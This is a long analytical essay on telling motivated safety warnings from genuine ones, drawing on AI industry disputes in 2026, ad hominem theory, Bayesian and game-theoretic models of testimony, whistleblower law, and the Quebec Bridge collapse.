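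The charge that large companies support safety rules to hurt smaller competitors makes economic sense. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it on complying, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. The large company might gain more from the start-up's failure than it spends on complying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among his company's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This is a good answer about start-ups, because an exemption removes the effect in the example. It is a weaker answer for large competitors and for developers who publish their models for anyone to run, because a future law might burden them much more.

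Others suspect that safety claims are advertising, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. OpenAI faced this suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That outcome is equally consistent with a publicity stunt and with honest caution.

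Talk of extinction is a risky way to sell AI, because it can frighten customers and investors and it invites laws that would restrict the company's own best products. In July 2026 roughly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Slowing development could cost their employers a great deal, although a company in the lead might welcome a rule that kept every company in its current position.

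The companies have something to gain from some regulation, but that shows only that they have an opportunity to overstate dangers. The case against Brown became strong when a newspaper published his letters. Nobody seems to have published similar evidence from an AI company, such as a memo proposing to overstate a danger.

### How people received Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a post on X that passed 150 million views. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months or so at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hajdari reports in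 *'A gamble with our lives'* that Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

Some replies addressed what he had said, while others were about him personally. The quotations from Evan Hubinger and Perry Metzger come from Cove's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*. The Daily Wire published the most detailed attack.

| Who replied | About his claims | About him |
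|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Staff "really do earnestly believe" it. He puts the risk at over 10% within the next decade | |
| Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, and senior staff are generally more worried | |
| Gary Marcus, an AI researcher | Cyberattacks and disinformation are serious risks, but he knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone | |
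| Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | The market, industry collaboration and work with government could reduce the harm | It is easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" |
| Perry Metzger, chair of a group that opposes heavy AI regulation | The threats are implausible and don't fit together | "They're nuts" |
| The Daily Wire | Coxon never explained how AI gets from hacking a website to destroying humanity | He is a "27-year-old kid", new to the company, with a suspicious motive |

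Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe depended on his own experience, so it was reasonable to ask how long he had worked with them. His age and tenure hardly mattered once Hubinger and Marks, who were more senior, confirmed the claim. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Developers' sincere belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't settle whether it could. Marcus and The Daily Wire were right to ask how it would happen. Coxon's supporters did not endorse everything he wrote. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, a longer period than Coxon's. He considers the risk from present models low and is worried about future systems that improve themselves.

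Insanity is a poor explanation for warnings about AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, said that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, also warned of a catastrophic loss of control over AI. They may be wrong, but a critic would need to show where their arguments fail.

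The Daily Wire focused on motive, arguing that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and had staged the resignation to win regulation. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The Daily Wire fairly objected that nobody knew whether he still had a stake in OpenAI. Its evidence of a plot was much weaker. Officers of several groups that campaign on AI risk had reposted his message within 15 minutes, and those groups had received money on the advice of a fund linked to an Anthropic investor. But such campaigners would probably have reposted the message quickly without any plan, and Coxon denied coordinating with anyone.

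The article also dismissed Coxon because he was junior, yet treated his senior colleagues' agreement as a further sign of the scheme. By that standard, no employee's warning could count as evidence. Still, the article concluded that the concerns deserved serious attention even if the people raising them had bad motives, which is better than most of its argument would suggest.

Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic pause its planned sale of shares to the public until somebody had investigated the claims. He had been hostile to the company for a year, and a pause would have hurt it, but it was also sensible to ask for an investigation.

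### Slowing down as collusion

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and strengthen their safety measures. The same day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September, seeking to represent paying users across the United States, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

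The plaintiffs argue that competing companies normally improve their products as fast as they can, so an agreement to go slower gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to what they call "collective restraint".

This charge differs from regulatory capture because the plaintiffs don't need to prove that the executives exaggerated the danger. Competitors who sincerely believe in a hazard can still break antitrust law by agreeing on how to respond to it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's rule that forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept a defence that competition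 itself was harmful.

If the AI companies did agree to slow down, they probably could not defend the agreement just by showing that slower development is safer. But the plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement, and several executives can publicly support the same idea without making one. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least enable[d]" talks between the laboratories, which suggests he thought such talks still faced a legal obstacle. His statement doesn't rule out an understanding between the companies.

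A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. The July letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. An agreement among competitors to slow down would remove that pressure, but it would look much the same from outside whether the companies wanted safety or less competition.

The plaintiffs use a safety argument too. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. He is trying to win a case about the value of subscriptions, but he could still be right that the companies should not set the terms of a slowdown. A law could impose the same slowdown without a private agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking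 Congress for regulation.

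## How to tell a motivated safety argument from a genuine one

People often ask others to take their word for something, and then it is reasonable to ask how trustworthy they are. Their trustworthiness doesn't change the facts, though. Acid rain does the same harm to a lake no matter who describes it, which is why logic textbooks usually treat an attack on the person making an argument, called an *ad hominem*, as a fallacy.

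In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss an example in which Wilma argues that reports exaggerate acid rain and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of an American coal company, which she hadn't mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think this is a fair point because it gives listeners a reason not to take her claims at face value. But it doesn't refute her, and she must have a chance to answer. She could grant that people would expect a coal-company director to hold her view, and add that an independent agency had just investigated and agreed with it. She and Bob could then discuss the agency's report, where her position at the company matters much less.

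If Wilma had said that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for helping to run a coal company. Since he could attack her whatever she said, listeners learn nothing about acid rain from the attack. Krabbe and Walton conclude that Bob may place a burden on Wilma only if she can meet it. The extreme version of this attack, claiming that someone is so biased that nothing she says can count, is called poisoning the well. Walton (2006) analyses it in *Poisoning the Well* as a tactic for silencing an opponent.

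Many textbooks call Bob's move a "circumstantial" ad hominem. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses that name only for attacks on people whose actions conflict with what they argue. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child may fairly wonder whether the parent means it, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless. Walton therefore asks whether such an attack concludes only that the speaker's credibility is open to question, or that the claim itself is false. The weaker conclusion is often reasonable.

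Hitchcock goes further in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, arguing that people hardly ever draw the stronger conclusion. He asked a Canadian climate researcher why he had told an audience that most critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. The researcher agreed that he had meant it as a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments. Hitchcock's view seems too generous as a general account. When Sunny Balwani asked what made Erika Cheung think she was qualified to judge the Edison, he wasn't inviting anyone to scrutinise the failed checks. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even when the listener recognises that it is irrelevant.

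### What a warning is worth

Probability theory gives a more exact answer. Suppose that 5% of designs of a certain kind have a serious flaw. A disinterested engineer warns about 80% of the flawed designs and 10% of the sound ones. A competitor of the manufacturer warns about 90% of the flawed designs, but also about 60% of the sound ones, because she gains from any delay. There is also a test that anyone can repeat, which comes out positive for 90% of flawed designs and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound:

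| Evidence | Flawed designs with this evidence | Sound designs with this evidence | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The engineer warns | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The competitor warns | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| The competitor warns and the test is positive | about 41 | about 29 | 59% |
| The engineer warns and the test is positive | 36 | about 5 | 88% |

The competitor catches more of the real flaws than the engineer, but her warning is weaker evidence because she also objects to many sound designs. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not. It is 8 for the engineer's warning (80% ÷ 10%), 1.5 for the competitor's (90% ÷ 60%) and 18 for the test, whoever asked for it. The competitor's motive is therefore a reason to discount her testimony, but not to discount evidence that others can check.

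The rival's silence would be nearly as informative as the engineer's. She stays quiet about only 5 of the 50 flawed designs but 380 of the 950 sound ones, so if she says nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 1.3%, compared with 1.2% if the engineer says nothing. Her silence is quite reassuring because she has a strong motive to complain.

It matters that anyone can repeat the test. Suppose the competitor ran it 20 times on a sound design and published only a positive result. The chance of at least one false positive would be

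1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%,

so the published result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of 18. A report of a test is still testimony until somebody else runs the test or sees all the results.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, found that ordinary readers treat reports in roughly this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues. In one, a speaker says that a drug is safe because one experiment, or in another version fifty, found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address promising exciting news. Students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and *Science* more convincing than the email. The extra experiments also added more when the report came from *Science*. Probability theory predicts this, because a reader who doubts the email also doubts that the fifty experiments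 took place.

An unreliable source can therefore change a listener's mind only so far. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, use a simple model in which a source is either reliable or no better than a coin toss. If there is a 60% chance that an objector is reliable, and a reliable objector is always right, she will warn about a flawed design with probability

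0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

and about a sound one with probability 0.2. Her likelihood ratio is then 4, which takes a 5% probability to about 17%. Claiming to have overwhelming proof that nobody else may see can't raise it any higher.

An attack on a source also lowers a listener's confidence in a claim less when she already knows something about the subject. In one of Oaksford and Hahn's calculations, a listener with no opinion hears advice from a source she thinks almost perfectly reliable, and becomes 99.5% sure the advice is right. If she then learns that the source has only a 50% chance of being reliable, her confidence falls to 75%. If she had been 80% sure before hearing the advice, it would fall only to 92%. This is why finding out that a doctor smokes barely affects anyone's belief that smoking is harmful. Similarly, an engineer's grudge against her manager should matter much less to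 someone who has already seen the damaged part.

Oaksford and Hahn tested the model on 32 psychology students, who read dialogues in which one speaker attacks the source of a claim about a topic such as Ford cars. The students rated how far the other speaker should believe the claim, and the attack lowered their average rating from 50% to 37%. They gave the source less weight but did not ignore it, and the model fitted their answers well.

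Other researchers think people judge these attacks by the rules of fair discussion. Garssen's *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* reports that people consistently rate clear cases as unreasonable. The two findings are compatible, because somebody can think an attack is unfair and still believe the victim less. However, Bhatia and Oaksford's *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (2015) found that how much people changed their beliefs depended on how relevant the attack was as evidence, which the rule-based theory could not explain. Students reading about cars have nothing at stake, though, so these studies don't show that a manager whose launch is in danger would weigh an objector's interests as sensibly.

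The stopping rule shows when the discount affects a decision. If an accident would be ten times as bad as a delay, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of an accident is above 10%. The engineer's warning alone justifies stopping, because it puts the probability at 30%. The competitor's warning puts it at only 7%, but can still justify a test. If D is the loss from a delay, proceeding after the competitor's warning has an expected loss of about 0.73D. Running the test and stopping only if it is positive reduces that to about 0.19D, plus the price of the test, so the test is worth buying at up to about 0.55D. Before she spoke, it was worth only about 0.36D. If an accident would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 0.1%, and every probability in the table is so far above it that there would be no point in arguing about the competitor's motives.

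### What interested parties reveal

These calculations assume that the competitor raises safety concerns at a fixed rate, like a faulty alarm. But people choose their words based on how they expect listeners to react, and economists have studied what listeners can still learn from them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses claims that the listener can't verify. In a simple example of the model, an objector knows how severe a hazard is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The decision-maker wants precautions that match the severity, while the objector always wants 10 points more. If the decision-maker believed his exact figures, he would report a hazard of 50 as 60. She would learn to subtract 10, he would respond by adding 20, and soon his exact figures would be meaningless.

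Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose he calls anything below 30 "minor" and anything above it "serious". She then sets precautions at 15 or 65, the average severity in each range. When the hazard is exactly 30, he wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 he prefers 15, and above 30 he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted only 2 extra points of precaution, he could credibly use up to five categories. If he wanted 25 or more, nothing he said would be informative. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

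A decision-maker should therefore pay less attention to an interested objector's exact estimate than to whether he calls the hazard serious at all. False suspicion also does harm in the model, because if the decision-maker wrongly thinks that a sincere engineer wants far more caution than she does, she will ignore even his judgement of whether the hazard is serious. He can't persuade her with words alone, so he needs to offer evidence she can check.

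Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied information that a decision-maker can verify, so that parties can hide it but not fake it. A sceptic can learn from silence about such information. Suppose a company has tested its product and could publish a result that everybody would believe. If the result is excellent, the company publishes it. Silence then means the result is less than excellent, so a company with a good result also publishes, to avoid being mistaken for one with a mediocre result. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a company with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

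For this to work, the decision-maker has to know what information the company has and what it wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that such a decision-maker may not need to hear from a competing party. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition between interested parties isn't generally enough to bring out the truth, though it helps if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of this condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

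Someone with a reason to publicise bad news must also have the evidence. The Titan's critics in the industry had reason to publicise bad news about its hull, but OceanGate had the test results. If every manufacturer uses the same unsafe valve, none of them has a reason to publicise the problem, because none wants customers to find out. Even a company with a good result may keep quiet for an innocent reason, such as protecting a trade secret or a patient's privacy. A decision-maker who suspects that such a reason is an excuse can ask the company to show the result to someone who has promised to keep it confidential.

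### Six tests

In a real dispute, nobody knows how often a particular objector would warn about a sound design. The tests below help estimate this. Each has a counterpart for the person who says the system is safe, whose job or fortune may depend on it.

| Asked of the objector | Asked of the person who says it is safe |
|---|---|
| Does she name a specific hazard? | Which failures has he ruled out, and how? |
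| What finding would change her mind? | What finding would make him stop? |
| Is her remedy no broader than the hazard? | Is his reassurance no broader than his evidence? |
| Does she hold her own work to the same standard? | Would he accept the same evidence from a competitor? |
| Does speaking up cost her anything? | What does he lose if he is wrong? |
| Will she accept an outside check? | Will he? |

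One sign of a genuine safety argument is that it names a specific hazard, which other people can examine and possibly disprove. Engineers can test whether a cold rubber seal keeps up with a widening gap, but they can't do much with a general feeling that a booster is unsafe. Specificity can mislead, though, because details are easy to produce. Harold Brown could give exact voltages for his experiments on dogs while hiding his links to Edison's company. An honest objector may also be vague because they haven't been allowed to investigate, as when NASA's managers refused Rodney Rocha pictures of Columbia's wing.

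One way to test a safety objection is to ask the objector what finding would change her mind. Someone whose conclusion comes from her interests will find this hard to answer, because she wants the same outcome whatever the facts are and because naming a finding exposes her to public defeat. But she can cheat by asking for something nobody could supply, such as hundreds of successful flights before the first passenger. An honest objector may also struggle to answer, because for some real hazards no affordable test would settle the matter. The same question is useful for people who argue that something is safe. When Karl Stanley asked Stockton Rush what criteria he would use to stop diving in the Titan, Rush gave none.

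The remedy an objector proposes often reveals more about their motive than the hazard they cite, because an interested party profits from the remedy. A bootlegger wants liquor shops to close on Sundays so that people will buy from him instead. If an objector worried about a battery asks for a ban on all repairs by independent shops, it is worth asking why the ban includes repairs that don't involve the battery. Some hazards do need a broad remedy, however. Asbestos producers argued for "controlled use", but many countries decided that only a ban would protect people. A narrow remedy can also be self-serving if it forbids a material that only one competitor uses.

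The equivalent mistake in a reassurance is to claim more than the evidence supports. Lawrence Mulloy did this when he cited seal tests at 30°F to argue for launching Challenger on a colder morning.

If an objector holds her own work to the same standard, that suggests she believes in it. Walton's main example of someone failing this test is Rocco DiSpirito, a New York chef who supported a boycott of Canadian snow crab in protest at the seal hunt. Sealers called him a hypocrite because he served foie gras, made from the livers of force-fed geese. That was a reason to doubt how much he cared about cruelty to animals, but it was not evidence about how seals die. Someone who fails the test may even be well informed; a smoker, for example, may know better than most people how hard it is to stop. It is also a mistake to be too impressed by a company that already meets the standard it wants to impose,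 because the rule would cost it nothing and might ruin a rival.

Personal risk can make a warning much more credible. Suppose that objecting would probably end an engineer's career, so she objects to only 40% of flawed designs and 2% of sound ones. Her likelihood ratio is 20, so her warning raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to 51%, compared with 30% for the disinterested engineer who risks nothing. But she stays silent on 60% of flawed designs. If an organisation punishes objectors, the warnings it receives may be more credible, but it will receive far fewer of them.

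When someone speaks up despite a risk to herself, that is evidence that she believes what she says, but she may be mistaken. Rush trusted his life to the Titan's hull and was wrong about its safety. She may also be risking less than it seems if she expects a reward or a book contract, or was about to lose her job anyway. A warning from someone who risks nothing may still be sincere, and in a safety dispute a retired engineer may be the only person who can speak without endangering a career. Krabbe and Walton describe a retired Dutch general who argued in 1990 for sending ground troops to the Gulf, and whose grandson replied, "You don't have to go there." That was a fair comment on who would bear the risk, but it didn't show that the policy was wrong.

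The most useful test is probably whether someone will accept an outside check, because it can replace testimony with evidence. An objector who is bluffing, or a manager who knows his product is unsafe, should expect the check to expose them. But a competitor who profits from delay will accept a two-year review whatever it finds, so a better test is whether an objector would accept a quick check with a fixed end date and withdraw the objection if it found nothing. It may be reasonable to refuse a particular reviewer who works for the other side, but refusing every reviewer is much harder to excuse.

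A decision-maker who applies these tests only to objectors will get a distorted result. Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on the launch says "it's safe" about 95% of sound designs and 70% of flawed ones. If 5% of designs are flawed, his reassurance lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 3.7%, so it is of little use. He is still right more than nine times out of ten when he says it, because most designs are sound.

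### Two warnings scored

Edison had a rival to defeat when he campaigned against alternating current, whereas Charles Camarda had no known financial interest in delaying the mission when he objected to the Artemis II heat shield.

| Test | Edison on alternating current, 1889 | Camarda on the heat shield, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific hazard | Yes: electrocution by high-voltage wires | Yes: chunks of char breaking off on re-entry |
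| Finding that would change his mind | No: he said that nobody could make it safe | Partly: he wanted a model that could predict the damage, which nobody had |
| Remedy no broader than the hazard | No: he wanted to prohibit the whole system | Partly: he objected to one heat shield, but the wait had no clear end |
| Same standard for his own side | Mostly: he had buried his own wires at great expense | Yes: he admitted that the better model he favoured couldn't predict the damage either |
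| Personal cost | No: he stood to gain | Unclear: he had left NASA and published a book about its failings |
| Outside check | Unclear | Yes: he had asked for outside experts since 2023 |

Camarda does better on most of the tests, but his main prediction seems to have been wrong. Edison was right that the wires over New York were killing people, even though he does badly on the tests. They were still of some use in his case, because he failed on his remedy, which deserved to be rejected.

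NASA's reassurance about the heat shield gets a mixed score too. NASA made a prediction that an inspection could have disproved, but it redacted most of the independent review.

Nobody appears to have validated these six tests as a set. Hindsight could also have biased the scores above, since both outcomes are known, and several answers could reasonably be different. A proper study would need old warnings, including false alarms and warnings that decision-makers heeded, scored by people who didn't know how each had turned out. It would have to measure sincerity and truth separately, and sincerity would be very hard to establish. Until someone does this, adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a refusal of any outside check might matter more than good answers to the other five questions.

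### How the law moved away from motive

Whistleblower laws once depended heavily on judging motives, but several have largely stopped doing so. In Britain, a worker's report normally had to be made "in good faith" to count as a protected disclosure. Courts took this to exclude people whose main motive was ulterior, even if the report was true. A nurse who reported a dangerous doctor mainly because she hated him could lose her protection, even though his patients were in just as much danger.

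Dame Janet Smith criticised this rule in her inquiry into Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who had murdered his patients for years. Skadden's *Whistleblower protection in the UK* (2013), a law firm's briefing, explains that she thought the requirement put the focus on the messenger instead of the message. She wrote that encouraging disclosures would serve the public even when the messenger's motives "might not have been entirely altruistic". The briefing adds that motives are rarely clear-cut, and that bad feeling between worker and employer often comes from the employer's own conduct. An engineer whose manager has ignored three warnings may well be angry by the fourth, and under a strict test of motive the manager could use that anger to discredit her.

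Parliament changed the rule with the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. A worker must now reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, which generally excludes private disputes such as one about her own holiday pay. Protection no longer depends on good faith, but according to the Act's official notes, a tribunal can cut compensation by up to 25% if the worker did not act in good faith.

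Solicitors Journal's *Employment* called the change remarkable and complained that even a "malicious, spiteful or nearly blackmailing disclosure" would no longer defeat a claim. That is true, but a spiteful worker still has to show reasonable grounds for what she reported. If she has them, punishing her would deter other people from reporting similar information. The reduction in compensation is a sensible compromise, because a tribunal can show disapproval of her conduct and still hold the employer liable.

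The United States made a similar change for federal employees in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, under which a disclosure doesn't lose protection because of the employee's motive. The employee must still reasonably believe that the information is evidence of wrongdoing, or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) likewise says that motives should be irrelevant to protection. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, workers qualify only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true.

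The United Nations Convention against Corruption still takes the older approach. It asks countries to consider protecting people who report "in good faith and on reasonable grounds", as quoted in *Overview of whistleblower protection*. A country that follows that wording closely could still allow an employer to challenge the worker's motives.

Reasonable belief is easier to judge than motive because other people can examine most of the evidence for it. A tribunal can look at the test results the worker saw, ask what a competent person in her position would have concluded from them, and hear from colleagues who saw the same results. The tribunal is deciding whether her employer may punish her, not whether the hazard is real. A worker can have reasonable grounds and still be wrong, so the law may protect her even if engineers find nothing to fix. A decision-maker may also give a rival's bare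 assertion less weight than a disinterested engineer's, in line with the calculations above, without punishing the rival for making it.

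## What independent expert review has caught and missed in engineering

Honest engineers sometimes refuse an outside check too. In 1903 Theodore Cooper was consulting engineer for a railway bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec, designed to have the longest cantilever span yet built. When the Canadian government proposed that a second engineer examine and correct the plans, Cooper wrote: "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." The government gave way. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, the half-built bridge collapsed on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers, and only 11 of those on the span survived.

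### The Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge Company was short of money for years. It hired Cooper to check the plans of the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania, which designed and built the bridge. Cooper lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and changed the specifications to allow higher stresses in the steel. R. C. Douglas, the government's bridge engineer, criticised those stresses in a report in July 1903. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) prints the letters that followed.

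Douglas's superior, Collingwood Schreiber, sided with Cooper on the specifications, but wanted to hire another bridge engineer to review each drawing. Cooper objected partly out of pride, but he also argued that everyone would really rely on whichever engineer had the last word, and that the arrangement would not speed up the work. Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, lobbied hard against the plan because he wanted Cooper's approval to be final. Cooper travelled to Ottawa and got his way. Schreiber still had to approve every plan formally, but in practice Cooper's signature settled the matter, and Douglas had no further say.

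A second engineer could have found the design's most basic error with arithmetic. A bridge has to carry its own weight, so designers estimate the weight, draw the parts, calculate what those parts would weigh, and revise the estimate. Peter Szlapka, Phoenix's designing engineer, never revised his. In April 1904 he expected the bridge to need at most about 62.7 million pounds of steel. The steel in the finished drawings came to 73.3 million pounds, 17% more.

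Cooper did check the weights. He asked Szlapka whether his staff had estimated them carefully, then added up the loads and found that they covered the estimated total. This could have revealed a slip in the addition but not a bad estimate, because he was comparing one of Phoenix's figures with another. Early in 1905 the drawings were nearly finished, and anyone could have used them to calculate the weight of one arm to within about 2%. Cooper learned that the estimate was too low from an inspector's report on the steel a year later, when part of the bridge was already standing. He put the extra stress at 7 to 10%, judged it safe and let the work continue. The Royal Commission thought the error alone was enough to condemn the bridge.

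The bridge fell before that error could have its full effect. Its lower chords, the beams that took the compression, each consisted of four steel ribs tied together by latticework that was too weak. A reviewer might have missed this. The Royal Commission found that engineers of the time did not know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically. But a reviewer with time to think could have asked for tests, which the designers had not done.

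Cooper had no such time. He was nearly 70, in poor health, and based in New York, more than 800 km from the site, as Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* points out. The company gave him no staff and paid him too little to hire enough of his own. He spent his time on details that a junior could have checked, and never visited the site while the steelwork was going up. His reputation still gave everyone what the Royal Commission called "a false feeling of security".

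The warnings came from people much less eminent than Cooper. On 6 August 1907 Norman McLure, his inspector at the site, reported bent ribs at a joint in a lower chord. Deans thought the bend dated from the factory, and Cooper suspected something had struck the steel. McLure was sure it had appeared under load. On 27 August he measured a rib in another chord that was 57 mm out of line, up from 19 mm within the previous two weeks, according to Engineers Ireland.

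The foreman said he would stop work, but changed his mind overnight. Edward Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, went along with him and wrote that a halt would be bad for morale and might lose them their workforce for the season. Phoenix's engineer on site argued that the bends must be old, because the calculated stresses were still well below what the designers had allowed for. His argument assumed that the design was right, but the bends were evidence that it might not be.

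McLure took the news to New York in person. Shortly after noon on 29 August, Cooper telegraphed Phoenix in Pennsylvania to add no more load. He expected this to bring quicker action than a message to Quebec. Deans found the telegram at about three o'clock and waited for McLure to arrive. They then put off the decision until morning, and the bridge fell at almost the same minute. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody could have saved the bridge by then, but that better judgement might have saved the workers.

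It also advised that several engineers should examine the unproven features of any entirely new kind of structure, though it conceded that the best engineers of the day would have approved of relying on one man. The government appointed a board of engineers for the replacement bridge, which used far more steel and still stands. But in 1916, while workers were lifting the centre span into place, a casting in the lifting equipment broke and the span fell into the river, killing 13 people.

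### How many errors a check could catch

The best-known attempt to estimate how often review could catch engineering errors is Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), which examined about 800 structural failures from insurance files. They judged that careful reading by the next person to handle the documents could have caught 32% of the errors behind these failures, and that additional checks could have caught another 55%. That leaves 13% that nobody could reasonably have been expected to find.

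Those figures fit what engineers believe about the causes of failure. The German-language essay *Grundsätzliches zum Sicherheitsbegriff* attributes most failures to someone overlooking an important consideration rather than to freak loads or unexpectedly weak materials. Love et al. (2011) cite Matousek and Schneider's research for the claim that gross errors can cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and similar structures. If oversight is the usual problem, a check by a second person is an obvious remedy.

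But hindsight affects these percentages too, because people judged whether each error was detectable when they already knew where it was. A real check might still have missed an error it could have caught. If real checks found 60% of the errors that Matousek and Schneider considered detectable, they would catch about 52% of all errors (0.6 × 87%) and miss the other 48%.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. The insurers' files leave out the errors that a checker found in time, just as accident files leave out the warnings that managers heeded. The errors that remain may well be harder to find than average.

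The same problem affects a North American survey of 275 errors in concrete structures. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) reported that about three-quarters were discovered when the structure collapsed (39) or showed distress such as cracks, leaks or sagging (172). Checkers therefore found at most about a quarter of these errors first. That share probably understates how many errors checkers catch, because engineers who correct a mistake on a drawing before anyone pours concrete have little reason to remember it years later for a survey.

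Tests of checkers avoid some of these difficulties. At seminars on preventing professional liability claims, organisers gave structural engineers a set of drawings and asked them to find as many errors as they could. Structure magazine (2014) reports that the number each engineer found varied widely. The organisers then handed out a checklist and repeated the exercise. The magazine presents this as proof of the power of checklists, but it is weaker evidence than that because people should find more errors the second time they check the same drawings anyway.

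*Checking Models in Structural Design* compares designers who check their own work, independent engineers who check it in detail, and engineers who look over the design as a whole. The researchers surveyed how well each method worked and fitted mathematical models to the results, but they had limited data and called their findings preliminary. *Error Control in Member Design*, a related study, simulates the design of one roof beam in a steel-framed building. In the simulation, two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error, and checks were most effective when each caught 60 to 90% of errors.

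More recent work has focused on the conditions that make errors likely. Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, surveyed the Dutch construction industry and asked experts to estimate how much different working conditions change the probability of a mistake. Those estimates could help a manager decide which tasks to check most carefully. But they are expert opinion, and nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to assign an extra reviewer to some real projects at random.

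### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Suppose a design contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers misses 40% of them. If they err independently, the second misses 40% of what the first missed, so

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

of the errors get past both. But errors that are hard for one person to see are usually hard for another. If the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed, the share that gets past both is

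0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

| | Errors the first reviewer missed | How many of those the second catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Reviewers with similar blind spots | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The second reviewer can be equally good in both rows. In the lower one, she finds 60 of the 100 errors, but her colleague has already found 48 of those, so together they leave 28. A weaker reviewer who misses 60% of errors, but whose misses are independent of his, would leave only 24. It can therefore be better to hire someone from a different background than someone slightly more skilled who trained at the same firm.

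John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in a software experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, working from the same specification without consulting one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were good, failing on average in fewer than one test in a thousand. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in roughly 125 of the million tests, but they did so in 1,255.

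Different students made mistakes on the same unusual cases because some parts of the problem were harder, not because they had copied each other. The experiment was about writing programs rather than reviewing them, and professionals might have shared fewer mistakes. A majority vote among three programs still failed much less often than a typical single program. A second opinion was therefore valuable, but much less so than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

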